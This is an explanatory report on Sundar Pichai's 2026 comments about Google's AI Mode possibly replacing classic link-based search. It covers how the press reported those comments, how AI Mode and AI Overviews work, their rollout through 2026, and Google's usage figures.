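# Sundar Pichai on AI Mode replacing classic Google search, and on AI as "more profound than electricity or fire"

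## What Pichai said, and how it was reported

Sundar Pichai has been chief executive of Google since 2015 and of its parent company, Alphabet, since 2019. He grew up in Chennai, joined Google in 2004, and rose through his work on the Chrome browser. Alphabet has other businesses, such as the self-driving car company Waymo, but most of its income comes from Google, and the largest part of that comes from advertisements on search pages. Nusca (2026), writing in Fortune, put Alphabet's value at $4.7 trillion in May 2026.

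Two earlier remarks by Pichai were in the news in June 2026. The first was reported as saying that he is comfortable with AI Mode, Google's conversational search, replacing the familiar page of links. It comes from a podcast interview on 20 May, in which he said something narrower than the headlines suggest. The second, that AI is "more profound than electricity or fire", dates from January 2018.

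Classic Google search returns a ranked page of links to websites, with advertisements among them. People often call it the "ten blue links", after the number and colour of the results on a traditional page. An AI Overview is a short AI-written answer that Google puts above the links on an otherwise ordinary results page. AI Mode replaces the ranked list with an AI-written answer that links to its sources, and the user can ask follow-up questions, much as with a chatbot. Chow (2026), in *How Google Is Quietly Turning Millions of People Into AI Users*, sees major consequences from both features for publishers and retailers, who depend on people visiting their websites.

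When someone clicks a link on Google and lands on another company's site, the visit counts as referral traffic. Google Zero is the prospect that this traffic falls to almost nothing. Some people in the business also use the phrase for a planning rule that a company should budget as if Google will one day send it no visitors.

### The interview of 20 May

On Tuesday 19 May 2026, Google executives spent two hours on stage at I/O, the company's annual developer conference, talking mostly about AI. Nusca reports that they announced, among many other things, a larger search box redesigned for questions in everyday language and for AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks for the user).

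The next day Pichai spoke with the two hosts of Hard Fork, a technology podcast from The New York Times. One host remarked that Google's new model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, had been out for a day, which dates the interview. The episode, Hard Fork's *Our Field Trip to Google I/O + A Sit-Down With Sundar Pichai* (2026), came out on 22 May. A 28-minute video of the interview alone, Hard Fork's *Sundar Pichai on A.I. Backlash, the Future of Work* (2026), followed on 28 May. Search took up less than three minutes of it. In their episode notes, the hosts described the interview as covering the public's souring on AI, advice for graduates and Google's place in the AI race, but didn't mention search.

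The written versions of the interview differ in small ways. A machine-made transcript of the video turns Pichai's speech into finished sentences. The excerpts in Search Engine Journal's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Is OK With AI Mode Replacing Classic Search*, the article behind the first June headline, keep more of his false starts and are probably closer to what he said. The differences matter in only one place in the passage on search.

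A host said many people expect classic search to go away at some point, leaving AI Mode as the default. Google had not done that, and anyone who wanted the ten blue links could still have them. The host asked whether Google would ever "rip the band-aid off" and switch to AI Mode completely.

Pichai did not answer yes or no. He said it was important to "bring users along the journey" and added, "I try not to get ahead of that." In favour of the move, he said that users were responding well to the changes so far, which Google could see in its "long-term metrics" (he did not say which ones), and that Google had made AI Mode easier to reach. As reasons for caution, he said that people want search to be fast and use it to connect with what is on the web. He expected Google to stay "methodical". He also called the process "a continuum", a word that appears in Search Engine Journal's excerpt but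 not in the tidied transcript.

The two versions differ on what Pichai said next about links. In the transcript of the Hard Fork video, he says, "I don't see sources and links going away", and adds that they will always be there. In the rougher version, he says "But I don't see", stops, and starts again: "Sources and links will always be there as part of it." Both versions contain the promise that links will remain, so it is safe to attribute it to him. The rougher version leaves unclear what he was about to deny. He may have meant that he did not see links going away, as in the transcript. He may equally have been about to say that he did not see classic search going away, which would have answered the question directly.

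Pichai's promise is also modest. AI Mode already links to its sources, so Google could retire the ranked list of results without breaking the promise. Publishers therefore learn very little from it about whether the results page will survive.

The second question was about money. One host said the other had told him on the ride down that he had barely done a traditional Google search in the past year. Was this the kind of user Pichai wanted, or did hearing about him "send you a little chill", given how well traditional search advertising pays? Pichai's reply is loosely worded, but it seems to contain this argument:

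1. AI Mode and agents will do much more for users than Google could do for them ten years ago.
2. The economic value of a service depends on the total value it gives its users.
3. So there will be a way to make AI search pay, through subscriptions and advertising together.

In the third step, Pichai said he felt "comfortable" that "the right models will continue to be there". He meant business models, specifically "a combination of subscription and ads". He closed by saying that Adam Smith's rules do not change in the new world, presumably meaning that a company that offers something valuable can find a way to charge for it.

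The argument has a gap between its second and third steps. A service can be very valuable to its users while its owner earns little from it, particularly when rivals offer something similar, and Pichai said in the same answer that users now have more competitors to choose from. This is a reason to doubt his confidence about revenue, but revenue is still what he was confident about. Neither host asked whether he was comfortable with AI Mode replacing classic search, and he did not say that he was.

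### From the interview to the headline

Search Engine Journal is a trade publication for people who help websites rank well in search engines, so its readers have a stake in the survival of the ranked list. It published its article on 4 June, fifteen days after the recording. Roger Montti, who wrote the article, has worked in the field for 25 years.

His headline, that Pichai "Is OK With" the replacement, combines the claim that AI Mode is replacing classic search, or will replace it, with the claim that Pichai does not mind.

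There is a decent case for both. If Pichai meant to keep the classic page, he had an easy opportunity to say so and didn't take it. Every change he described along the continuum moves users towards AI Mode, and he mentioned none that moves them back. When the hosts presented him with a user who had switched entirely to AI Mode, he expressed no regret and explained why Google would still earn money. If he thinks the new product serves people better and isn't worried about losing income from the old one, it is natural to say that he is OK with the change.

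However, the host raised the idea of full replacement, and Pichai declined to make a forecast about it. He gave no date and announced no plan, though a reader who saw only the headline would probably think he had endorsed one. The headline is a poor report of what he said, although it is a reasonable inference about his attitude. "Pichai Is Not Worried About Revenue if Users Move to AI Mode" would have been accurate.

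The article is less careful than its headline and contradicts itself about links. Montti first writes that Pichai confirmed sources and links "will always be a part of" the AI answers. A few paragraphs later, he introduces the quotation by saying they "won't always be a part of Search". The quotation supports the first version. Separating AI answers from search as a whole doesn't resolve the contradiction, because AI answers are part of search and Montti doesn't make that distinction. The second version is probably a slip, perhaps encouraged by the broken-off "I don't see".

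Some of his other readings go further than the interview does:

- A subheading has Google content to replace "The Search Advertising Model". Pichai named advertising as one of the two things that would pay for AI search.
- Montti objects that Pichai's comparison of AI with the spreadsheet sidesteps the damage to websites. Pichai made that comparison in reply to a question about job prospects for new graduates, where websites had not come up.
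- He sets Pichai's claim that users respond positively against public hostility to AI, as if the second disproved the first. People can dislike what AI does to electricity bills or to jobs and still prefer AI Mode to a list of links. The real weakness of Pichai's claim is that he named no metric, so nobody outside Google can check it.
- He concludes that Pichai is confident the web can live on "visibility", meaning that a site's name appears in an answer whether or not anyone clicks. Neither host asked about publishers' income, and Pichai expressed no view on it.

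Search Engine Journal's distinction between visibility and referral traffic, which underlies that last point, is nonetheless sound and the most useful thing in the article. If an answer already gives readers everything, the publisher linked below it gets a credit but no visitor. Pichai promised that the links would stay, but made no promise about how many people would follow them.

He did face that question within the week, in an interview recorded on 26 May for The Verge's podcast Decoder. The host, Nilay Patel, asked him whether publishers are right to plan for no search referrals at all (PPC Land, 2026). Montti returned in the autumn to the headline's other claim, that classic search is on its way out. In *Google's Q3 Earnings Call Casts Shadow Over Classic Search*, Montti (2026) interpreted Alphabet's October results call as pointing to a future that could leave the old search page "on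 the margins". That is a somewhat weaker claim than replacement, and because it comes from the same writer, it is not independent support for his reading of the May interview.

### The line about electricity and fire

The second June headline did not come from a new interview. On 9 June, the technology site TechRadar ran the line in *Quote of the day by Google CEO Sundar Pichai* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026), part of a column that reprints well-known sayings, and filed it under opinion. Pichai had made the remark more than eight years earlier, and more tentatively, to the journalists Kara Swisher and Ari Melber. Android Authority quoted him at the time as saying that AI was more profound than, "I don't know, electricity or fire". TechRadar's headline leaves out the "I don't know".

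On Hard Fork in May 2026, he made a related but different claim, calling AI "the most profound technology humanity will ever work on". Every version of the interview has those words, but the versions differ on how the sentence begins. The machine-made transcript has "AI is". Business Chief's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Acknowledges Growing AI Concerns* has "AI is always viewed as", which would make it a report of what other people think. That is odd English and an odd thing for him to say, and it may well be a mishearing of "AI, I've always viewed as". If so, tidying the machine-made transcript has turned his long-held personal opinion into a bare assertion.

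The May sentence claims more than the old line in one respect, because it ranks AI above all future technologies as well as existing ones. It is also harder to test, because it names no specific technology and includes inventions that don't exist yet, while the old line compared AI with fire and electricity, which have histories to examine.

Pichai said this in response to a question about the backlash against AI, not while promoting a product. The host had just told him that in a New York Times poll that week, only about 16% of people called AI mostly good and about 35% called it mostly bad. Pichai attributed the results to the scale of the technology. He said that AI is advancing at an extraordinary pace, that humans did not evolve to process so much change, and that people are "rightfully" anxious. He would be surprised if they were not. He thought the outlook for jobs was better than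 the direst predictions, and he saw "something healthy" in the debate because a democracy needs citizens who make their preferences known.

This is a more generous response to bad polling than executives usually give, and Pichai accepted that the industry had work to do in showing the benefits of AI and in how it builds its infrastructure. But his explanation is also convenient for Google. If people are uneasy because the change is so large, their unease is further evidence that AI is important and need not count against Google's decisions. Some of the 35% may instead have judged particular uses of AI harmful.

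The poll was the New York Times/Siena national survey, published on Monday 18 May, two days before the interview, according to Axios' *Trump's economic polling is in freefall* (2026). AI was a side issue in it. Siena Research Institute's *New York Times/Siena National Survey of Registered Voters* leads with President Trump's approval rating, the war with Iran and the coming congressional elections. According to the news article *Donald Trump breaks five unwanted polling records within days*, interviewers spoke to 1,507 registered voters by telephone, in English and Spanish, between 11 and 15 May, and the margin of error was 2.8 percentage points either way.

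So the "people" in the host's question were registered voters, and the 19-point gap between the two answers is much too large to be sampling error. But the host's two figures add up to only 51%. About half of the voters took neither side, so the result doesn't show that the country has made up its mind against AI.

In a later poll in October, ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos found that 57% of Americans considered AI bad for society and 42% considered it good, as quoted in Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). The increase from May's 35% to 57% is not evidence of a growing backlash, because almost everyone in the October poll picked a side, while half of the voters in May did not. Among those in May who did, about 31% chose "good", compared with 42% in October. This doesn't prove that AI had become more popular, since the two polls also differ in their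 wording and in whom they sampled.

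## How AI Mode works, and how far it has replaced the page of links

"Classic search" can mean the page of links or the systems that produce it. AI Mode does away with the page but still uses Google's existing web index and ranking systems. If every search used AI Mode, Google would still produce ranked lists, but users would no longer see them.

### How classic search works

When someone types a query, Google searches a copy of the web that it made earlier, not the live web. In its guide for website owners, Google divides the work into three stages: crawling, indexing and serving results.

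Crawling means fetching pages, which Google does with automated programs called crawlers. There is no central list of all web pages, so crawlers discover many new ones by following links from known pages. Site owners can also submit a list of their pages. The crawlers download text, images and video, and run each page's code in a recent version of Chrome because many sites use code to load their content.

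In the indexing stage, Google's software analyses the pages and stores the results in the index, a database spread across thousands of computers. It groups pages with similar content and picks one to represent each group. It also records details that may help with ranking later, such as a page's language and usability. Some pages are not included in the index.

Users see only the last stage, in which Google's software searches the index for pages that match the query and ranks them by relevance and quality, using hundreds of factors, including the user's location, language and device. The query also affects the layout. "Bicycle repair shops" will probably bring up local businesses, while "modern bicycle" is more likely to bring up pictures. Advertisers can buy space on the results page, but Google says it doesn't accept payment to rank a page higher or crawl it more often.

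### How AI Mode answers a question

The most detailed public description of how AI Mode works is Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (March 2025), written when AI Mode was still an experiment. Google has since replaced Gemini 2.0, the language model behind AI Mode, with newer models, but its current guide to AI features describes much the same method.

The model first works out what the user wants from the question, which can run to several sentences or include a picture. For a complicated question, it also plans its searches and adjusts the plan based on the results. Google's *Expanding AI Overviews and introducing AI Mode* gives the example of someone who asks how sleep tracking differs between a smart ring, a smartwatch and a tracking mat.

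In the next step, called query fan-out, the model turns one question into several searches, and Google runs them at the same time. For the question "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", Google's current guide gives three possible searches, covering good herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. The user never mentioned chemicals or prevention, so the model's choice of searches begins to shape the answer before it has read any pages.

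For each search, Google then retrieves web pages from its ordinary index, using its ordinary ranking systems. It also draws on the Knowledge Graph, its database of facts about people, places and things, and on shopping data for billions of products. Nikola Todorovic, a director of software engineering at Google Search, explained the process in a 1 May episode of the company's podcast, Search Off the Record (2026). In Search Engine Journal's transcript, he describes an AI Overview as "your normal search with perhaps a few fan outs", with a summary on top. He says AI Mode has its own newer infrastructure but is "still using the search".

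The model writes its answer from the retrieved pages to keep it accurate and up to date. Engineers call this grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation. Google also trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding statements that were likely to be accurate and that the retrieved material supported.

Some of an answer may come from the model's training rather than from a web page. Todorovic remarked that a language model can name the capital of France without searching for it. He didn't say how often AI Mode relies on such knowledge. When it does, a link beside the sentence can confirm the statement but isn't the model's source for it.

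AI Mode answers include links to supporting pages. To be linked, a page must be in Google's index and eligible to appear in ordinary results with a short text preview. Google also trains the model to identify when a link would be useful, for instance when the user will probably want to book tickets. If Google's systems have little confidence in the quality of an AI answer, AI Mode falls back to a set of web results. In the 2025 experiment, this was more likely with current events.

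The model keeps the context of the conversation for follow-up questions. A user who has asked AI Mode to compare cats and dogs can then ask "Which one lives longer?" and get an answer about cats and dogs. Google admits that the model may lose the context after several follow-ups, or may apply the old context to a question that the user meant as a fresh start.

AI Overviews use the same basic technique, but Google shows one only when its systems determine that it would add something to the classic results. They often don't appear, according to Google's *AI features and your website*. AI Mode and AI Overviews may use different models, so they can link to different sites for the same question.

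Google's patent documents fill in some details, although Google may never have built what they describe. In a passage that PPC Land quotes, the system combines a query with information about the user or the device, and a language model then generates "synthetic queries", which are reworked versions of the original. PatSnap's *Patent Drafting Analysis of Google LLC's Stateful Chat Search with Generative AI* covers an application for conversational search that Google filed in February 2024. The system it describes keeps a running record of the user's situation, including the results it has already shown.

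A patent on "thematic search" most closely matches Google's description of fan-out. According to Search Engine Journal, the system sorts search results into themes, can run further searches on sub-themes, and uses a language model to summarise each group. A second Search Engine Journal article says the method closely matches how Robby Stein, a vice-president of product for Google Search, has described AI Mode, but that the patent doesn't confirm Google uses it.

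In all these documents, Google doesn't give a typical number of searches for an ordinary AI Mode question. The only indication of scale is in *AI in Search*, where Google's head of search, Elizabeth Reid (2025), wrote that Deep Search, an option that spends minutes preparing a long report, can issue hundreds of searches. Google also doesn't explain how it chooses which of the retrieved pages to link to. The owner of a good page that never appears in AI answers therefore can't tell whether Google ranked it too low or the model never ran a search that would have found it.

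### Choosing a laptop in both systems

Suppose a student has $600 to spend on a laptop. The queries in this table are invented, but the steps follow Google's descriptions.

| | Classic search | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| What the student types | "best laptop under $600" | "I need a laptop for university under $600, mainly for essays and video calls. The battery has to last all day." |
| What Google searches | The index, for pages that match the query | The index several times, perhaps for "best student laptops under $600", "laptop battery life tests" and "how much memory for video calls", plus its shopping data |
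| What the student sees | Ads, possibly an AI Overview, and ranked links to reviews, shops and forums | A written recommendation of a few models, with product listings and source links |
| Where a click can lead | To an advertiser or to any site on the list | To a source, or to a product panel that is still on Google's page |
| What happens next | The student reads some reviews, learns that memory matters, and types a new query | The student asks "Which is the lightest?" without repeating the budget |

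The product panel in the table opens on the right side of the page when a user clicks a product in AI Mode, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Product Listings Tests AI-Generated Product Summaries* (2025).

Google says AI Mode can show a wider range of links than a classic search. The bigger change is that the student needs them less. A ranked list rarely settles which laptop to buy, so the student has to open at least one site. AI Mode gives a recommendation, so the student needs to click only to check it or to buy something. This probably puts review sites at greater risk of losing visits than shops. Shops could lose visits too, even when they make the sale, because Reid also announced a feature that lets Google complete a purchase on the user's behalf.

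The contrast is often weaker in practice than in the table. The ordinary results page may open with an AI Overview that names a few laptops, and if the student types a follow-up question there, AI Mode will answer it.

### The rollout since 2024

Google announced AI Overviews for users in the United States on 14 May 2024, according to a photo caption in Michigan Public's *Ask AI or just Google it?*. They arrived in other countries at different times, not reaching France until 22 July 2026, according to L'Internaute's *AI Overviews* (2026).

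AI Mode began on 5 March 2025 as an experiment in Labs, where people can opt in to features that Google is still testing. Google first invited subscribers to one of its paid plans. On 20 May 2025 Reid announced that AI Mode was rolling out across the United States as a new tab in Search, with no need to sign up. *Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026) says it opened to all American users on 1 May, but Google's announcement and another article in the same publication, PPC Land, give the date as 20 May. In October 2025 Google extended AI Mode to over 40 more countries.

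Pichai's plan in 2025 was to keep AI Mode as a separate tab and move features to the main page once they had proved successful. "You can view it as a continuum", he told the podcaster Lex Fridman, as quoted in Search Engine Land's *Sundar Pichai*. The word "continuum" is missing from the tidied transcript of his Hard Fork interview a year later but appears in the rougher version, and his earlier use of it is some reason to trust that version.

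Google has since moved the entry point for AI Mode steadily closer to the search box. In July 2025 it put a button inside the box on its home page, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Button Now On Home Page Search Box* (2025). That September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, posted that AI Mode would become the default. Two days later he said he had not meant that it was replacing the main search page.

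Google began testing a direct path from AI Overviews into AI Mode on phones on 1 December 2025 and made it official in late January 2026. Anyone who expanded an overview could now type a follow-up question, which AI Mode would answer. This probably brought more people into AI Mode than any new button did, because they could now get there without intending to use it. The expanded overview also covered the ordinary results until the user closed it, a design that Search Engine Roundtable's *Bad News* (2026) criticised as harmful to publishers.

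Google introduced the redesigned search box on 19 May 2026, the day before Pichai's interview. It expands as the user types, suggests ways to phrase a question, and accepts images, files, videos and open Chrome tabs. In *A new era for AI Search*, Google promised that people would still get a range of results, and said they could now go from AI Overviews into AI Mode worldwide, on phones and desktop computers. A shortcut to AI Mode sits below the box, according to 9to5Google's *Google gets 'intelligent' Search box redesign, information agents, mini apps, & more*. The search consultant Marie Haynes, quoted by PPC Land, said many in her field had feared that Google would make AI Mode the default that day. It didn't, but she added, "boy are we getting close to that".

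On 5 June, Moon (2026), in *Google experiments with sending Chrome searches straight to AI*, reported on a test of a more drastic change. Google seemed to be sending searches in Chrome Canary, its testing browser, straight to AI Mode, so users would have skipped the results page without pressing any special button. Google tries out features in Canary that may never reach the public, so the test is evidence only that Google was considering the idea.

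In August some users found that the "Google Search" button had disappeared from the home page and three new buttons had appeared: "Create images", "Ask about files" and "Brainstorm". Tom's Guide's *After 25 years, Google's iconic Search button is disappearing for some users* covered the test on 11 August. TechWyse's *Google Tests AI Shortcut Buttons on Desktop Homepage, Displacing Traditional Search Button* reported that the new buttons showed up in three browsers, but only for people who had not signed in. Search Engine Watch's *Google confirms new homepage buttons pointing to AI Mode* noted that Google had confirmed the test.

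Later that month, AI Overviews began opening to full length automatically for some queries. This change was less visible than the missing Search button, which got the headlines, but it probably mattered more, since anyone can search by pressing Enter. Google said its research had found that people considered Search more helpful this way and asked more follow-up questions, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Pushing Searchers Into AI Mode, Drops Show More Button*. When Android Authority's writer asked for definitions on a desktop computer, the overview opened fully every time, and many overviews filled the whole browser window, so the links appeared only after scrolling. On a phone, the overviews were still shortened.

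In September, Barry Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Search Bar Testing AI Mode Button Inside Search Results Page* that Google was also testing the AI Mode button in the search bar above the results.

### The missing button

On 30 October, however, a user named Len Raleigh posted that the AI Mode button had vanished from a private window in Chrome. He called it "just a test" and said he still had AI Mode on other machines and in other sessions. Schwartz (2026) relayed the report in *Google Testing Removing AI Mode From Search Bar* but could not reproduce the change. He suggested that Google might be hiding the button from a tiny group of people to compare their behaviour with everyone else's.

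The post attracted attention because it came two days after Google had told investors that it earns less from searches in AI Mode than from ordinary ones. Rijo traced how other outlets dropped Schwartz's caution and reported the removal test as fact, although their only evidence was that post. Google had not commented.

A second sighting came on 13 November, when the search consultant Glenn Gabe found a results page with no AI Mode tab, and an AI Overview without its "Ask anything" box. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Testing Dropping AI Mode Again*, could not reproduce that one either. Two sightings make it more likely that Google was running some kind of experiment, but they are poor evidence that it was pulling back from AI Mode, especially given what it released over the next two weeks.

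On 19 November Stein announced the worldwide rollout of a sidebar on the desktop home page that helps people return to their recent AI searches. The next day, Mehta (2026) reported in *Google's homepage is losing its iconic 'Google Search' button* that the new design also included the AI buttons from the August test and that Google was phasing out the Search button. On 25 November Google made the home page's AI Mode button a toggle that switches the page between ordinary search and AI Mode. Schwartz (2026) showed the change with an animation in *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like*.

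### The default in December 2026

The ordinary results page is still the default. Mehta wrote that typing a query and pressing Enter, or picking a suggestion, leads to regular results unless the user chooses AI Mode. The toggle arrived five days after that article, but Schwartz describes a change to the AI Mode button and doesn't mention any change to what people see if they don't use it.

Google has not replaced classic search with AI Mode, the change the Hard Fork host asked about. But a regular results page may now begin with an AI Overview, which may fill the screen and offer a box that leads into AI Mode. Someone can therefore read an AI answer before the links, or instead of them, without pressing an AI button.

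In May 2026, a year after AI Mode launched, Google reported that the feature had passed one billion monthly users and that the number of queries there had more than doubled every quarter since. These figures don't show how far AI Mode has displaced classic search, because Google did not give AI Mode's share of all searches, and a monthly user may have used it only once, perhaps by typing a follow-up question under an AI Overview. Google also said that total queries had reached a record in the previous quarter, so some of the activity in AI Mode may have added to classic searches rather than replaced them.

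### What users can turn off

Google offers no setting that turns off AI Overviews or AI Mode. PPC Land established this in June, according to Rijo. Corbett (2026) reached the same conclusion in October in *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search*, and Tangermann (2026) was still complaining about it on 8 November in *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews*. L'Internaute told its French readers that they could and should deactivate AI Overviews, but it may have meant a workaround.

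The main way to avoid AI Overviews is the Web filter, an option on the results page that leaves only plain links. AI Mode is easier to avoid because, for now, people can just not click its button or ask follow-up questions under an overview.

An academic argues in CNA's *I don't want AI in my online search* (2026) that disabling AI answers on the results page is technically possible. Google's Web filter supports this, since it already removes them for anyone who selects it. Google has therefore chosen not to offer a permanent switch, and people who want classic search have to keep selecting the filter.

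Two newer controls are easy to mistake for such a switch. One, described in August in *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* (Southern, 2026), lets website owners keep their pages out of Google's AI search features. The other is a user setting that Google announced on 30 November and plans to introduce worldwide in the coming months. It will let people keep their search history while refusing to let Google train AI on their future searches (McNeal, 2026, *Google Search will let you opt out of AI training*), but AI Overviews will still appear above their results.

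## Google's case for a gradual move to AI answers

Pichai and Reid have argued for AI answers piecemeal, in earnings calls, blog posts and interviews. Their combined argument is roughly that a list of links doesn't help much with a long or awkward question, so people used to cut such questions down to a few keywords or not ask them. When Google can answer these questions properly, people ask them, and then ask more. In their account, Google can't protect the old results page by leaving it unchanged, because rivals such as ChatGPT already offer AI answers. People who prefer those answers would leave, and websites would lose the visits that those people still make through Google. Google therefore has to change, but it can keep links in the answers and try each new feature in a less prominent part of Search before making it central.

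The step about websites is an inference from the rest of the argument, not a quotation, but it is probably Google's best reply to publishers who want the old search page back.

Google can also point to a precedent. On an earlier third-quarter call, a Wells Fargo analyst asked why the company didn't run two search engines, one for answers and one for links. Pichai replied that Google had begun answering questions about ten years before, with featured snippets, according to AdExchanger's *based on its q3 earnings maybe aiphabet should just change its name*. Featured snippets are short extracts from a single web page, shown above the results. They are a real but limited precedent, because a snippet repeats one site's words and readers know where to find the rest, while an AI answer combines several pages in new wording and gives less reason to open any of them. Pichai's reply also left the analyst's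 question open, since Google could still offer answers and links separately after years of mixing them.

Moving slowly has practical advantages too. Generating an answer takes more computing than ranking links, and Pichai had told Hard Fork that people want search to be fast. On the *Q1 2026 earnings call* in April, Pichai (2026) said Google had cut the wait for search results by more than 35% over five years while adding AI features. He also said core AI responses had become over 30% cheaper to produce since AI Overviews and AI Mode moved to Gemini 3. On the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Pichai (2026) said the cost of an AI Mode response was the lowest since launch. If Google had switched everyone over in the spring of 2025, it would have used a weaker model and paid more per answer.

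### From a separate tab to a single product

Under Pichai's 2025 plan, AI Mode would be a separate tab, and Google would decide which parts of it to copy into classic search. Even then, Google wanted more than a better results page. In the introduction to *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on the next AI platform shift*, his May 2025 interview with Pichai, Patel described a vision of search that felt "a lot more like custom app development".

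In April 2026 Pichai appeared on the podcast Cheeky Pint with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the investor Elad Gil. He said Search would become an "agent manager", within a decade according to PPC Land. Presumably he meant that someone who now searches for flights and hotels would ask for the whole trip, and Search would assign the work to agents and keep track of it. I Love SEO's *What he really said, what the docs confirm* (2026) treats this as the most consequential statement by a Google executive in years. That may be too strong, but people who work on websites were understandably alarmed, because an agent could read a dozen hotel sites and book a room without its user seeing any of them.

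A month later, on Decoder, Patel asked whether three Google products should be one product: the search box, Gemini Spark (an agent that keeps working after the user closes the device) and Canvas, which can write small custom programs for tasks such as planning. "It will," Pichai said, according to Search Engine Land. He compared the process to Notebooks, which began in Google's research tool NotebookLM and then spread through the Gemini products. He thought users shouldn't have to think about where a task runs. Reid seems to have been less certain, since she is quoted in another Search Engine Land headline as saying that Search and Gemini "may converge, or diverge further".

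By July Pichai was telling investors that Google had recently brought AI Overviews and AI Mode together into "one seamless Search experience". In October he added traditional search, describing a unified experience across all three, according to a Chinese translation of the call on the web portal NetEase (网易, *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会*, 2026). Kanchwala (2026) reports the same in English in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*.

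Each of these steps is small, but the position at the end is quite different from the one in 2025. Under the earlier plan, a feature had to work well in a separate tab before Google moved it into main search. If everything merges, Google never has to announce that classic search is over. This offers a more charitable explanation of why Pichai didn't answer the Hard Fork question about ripping off the band-aid. He may not think of AI Mode and classic search as two things, one of which will be switched off. Merging them also makes it hard to hold him to his promise of gradual change, because Google alone decides when a feature works well enough to move and hasn't published its standard.

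### What Pichai told Decoder

PPC Land gives 26 May as both the recording date and the publication date, so Patel and Pichai may have spoken slightly earlier. Patel's interview was tougher than Hard Fork's, at least on search.

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Pichai saw people take up AI faster than Google had expected, and he concluded that the company had the technology but was too slow. He merged its two AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, which he likened to making one department out of Stanford and MIT. He put Search under Reid because it "was split across many leaders", and he began running a weekly review that every AI product had to pass before release. "Search needed to move faster," he said. When Pichai calls the process methodical, he means small steps taken in quick succession.

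Patel then raised Google Zero, a term he has used since May 2022. Roger Lynch, chief executive of the magazine publisher Condé Nast, had said earlier in the month that he told his teams to plan as though they would get no search traffic. Condé Nast had forecast a decline three years running, and each time traffic fell further than expected.

Search Engine Land reports that Pichai rejected the idea of Google Zero, but in the quoted remarks he rejected it only as an aim. He said Google was "very committed" to connecting people with what is on the web, and he expected its products to reflect high-quality content that people like. But he said he wasn't "in a position to tell such an iconic publisher" how to plan. Search Engine Journal noted that he didn't directly address Lynch's point about the forecasts. Pichai did not say that Lynch's planning assumption was wrong, or give a level below which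 traffic would not fall.

His main explanation was that "the information ecosystem is so much broader beyond Google". This is partly right, because readers also find articles through social networks, newsletters and video, and a publisher can lose audience to these without Google doing anything. But it doesn't fit Lynch's complaint very well. Google said its total queries were at a record that spring, so people hadn't stopped searching. They were either searching for other things or clicking less on Condé Nast's pages.

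Pichai offered publishers one concrete improvement. Google now treats a publication as a preferred source for anyone who subscribes to it. This helps publishers keep their existing readers, but does much less for publishers that rely on search to find new ones. Search Engine Land adds that many publishers turned to subscriptions because search traffic had become unreliable.

He also argued that some of the lost visits were worth little. "Bounce clicks are going down," he said, meaning visits in which someone opens a result and goes straight back to Google. On this view, an AI Overview saves people from opening a page that wouldn't have helped them. Reid has made the same argument. In a blog post summarised by Chrome Unboxed, she said that AI was leading to more queries while total clicks stayed stable and their quality rose. If queries have risen and clicks have not, the average search now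 produces fewer clicks, by Google's own account. Google's defence then depends on the missing clicks having been worthless, but it has not released data that would let publishers check. Independent researchers have measured losses that are hard to dismiss as bounces.

Patel showed Pichai a search on his phone for "best Chromebook", a query Patel has followed for years. An AI Overview at the top confidently recommended a model. Below it were sponsored boxes, then a Reddit result with a different answer, then a New York Times result with a third. Pichai said the overview was "probably more opinionated than it should be" for that query and that there was scope for improvement. He also suggested that Google might have personalised the result for Patel, who replied that endless personalisation would create another problem by giving people inconsistent results.

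The Chromebook example counts against the claim that features reach main search only once they work. AI Overviews had been on the American results page for two years by then, and "best Chromebook" is an ordinary shopping query. The three different answers don't prove that the overview was wrong, since reviewers disagree about laptops, and Pichai conceded only that it was too confident. A defender of Google could also reply that "works" means better than the old page on average, which one bad result can't refute. That is fair, but the argument then depends on averages that come from Google's own figures.

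### The usage figures

In *Q3 earnings call*, Pichai (2025) reported that AI Mode had 75 million daily users, that its queries had doubled over the quarter, and that it was already increasing the total number of searches. In *Q4 earnings call*, he said that daily AI Mode queries per user in the United States had doubled since launch. The official text of that call, Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, also quotes him as saying that a "significant portion" of AI Mode queries now lead to a follow-up question. The best-known figure, the fastest year-on-year growth in search queries for five years, came with the results of 28 October 2026, and Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) also reported it.

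Few of these numbers can be compared with one another:

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Mode users | 75 million a day (Q3 2025) | Over 1 billion a month (Q2 2026) | No. Someone who uses AI Mode once a month appears only in the second |
| Length of AI Mode queries | Three times that of traditional searches (Q4 2025) | About three times (Q3 2026) | Yes |
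| AI Mode queries that go beyond text | Nearly one in six (Q4 2025) | One in five (Q3 2026) | Roughly. The later figure also counts documents |
| All Google searches | An all-time high (Q1 2026) | Fastest yearly growth in five years (Q3 2026) | No. One is a level and the other a rate, and Google gave a number for neither |

Query length is the best support for the claim that people ask harder questions when they expect better answers. AI Mode queries stayed about three times as long as ordinary searches while the product's audience grew enormously, so the difference isn't just a habit of early enthusiasts. But people probably take their long questions to AI Mode and type short ones, such as the name of a shop, into the ordinary search box. That would produce the same ratio even if nobody had changed the questions they ask. To show a change, Google would have to follow the same people before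 and after they started using AI Mode.

The growth record is harder to interpret. According to the Chinese translation and Abu-Fadel's *Alphabet says AI investments push Search query growth to fastest pace* (2026), Pichai credited AI investments with driving the growth and said it included commercial queries, searches by people who may be about to buy something. He gave no growth rate. Abu-Fadel also notes that Alphabet didn't say how many searches Google handles, how much of the growth came from each product, or whether AI answers were prompting extra follow-up questions.

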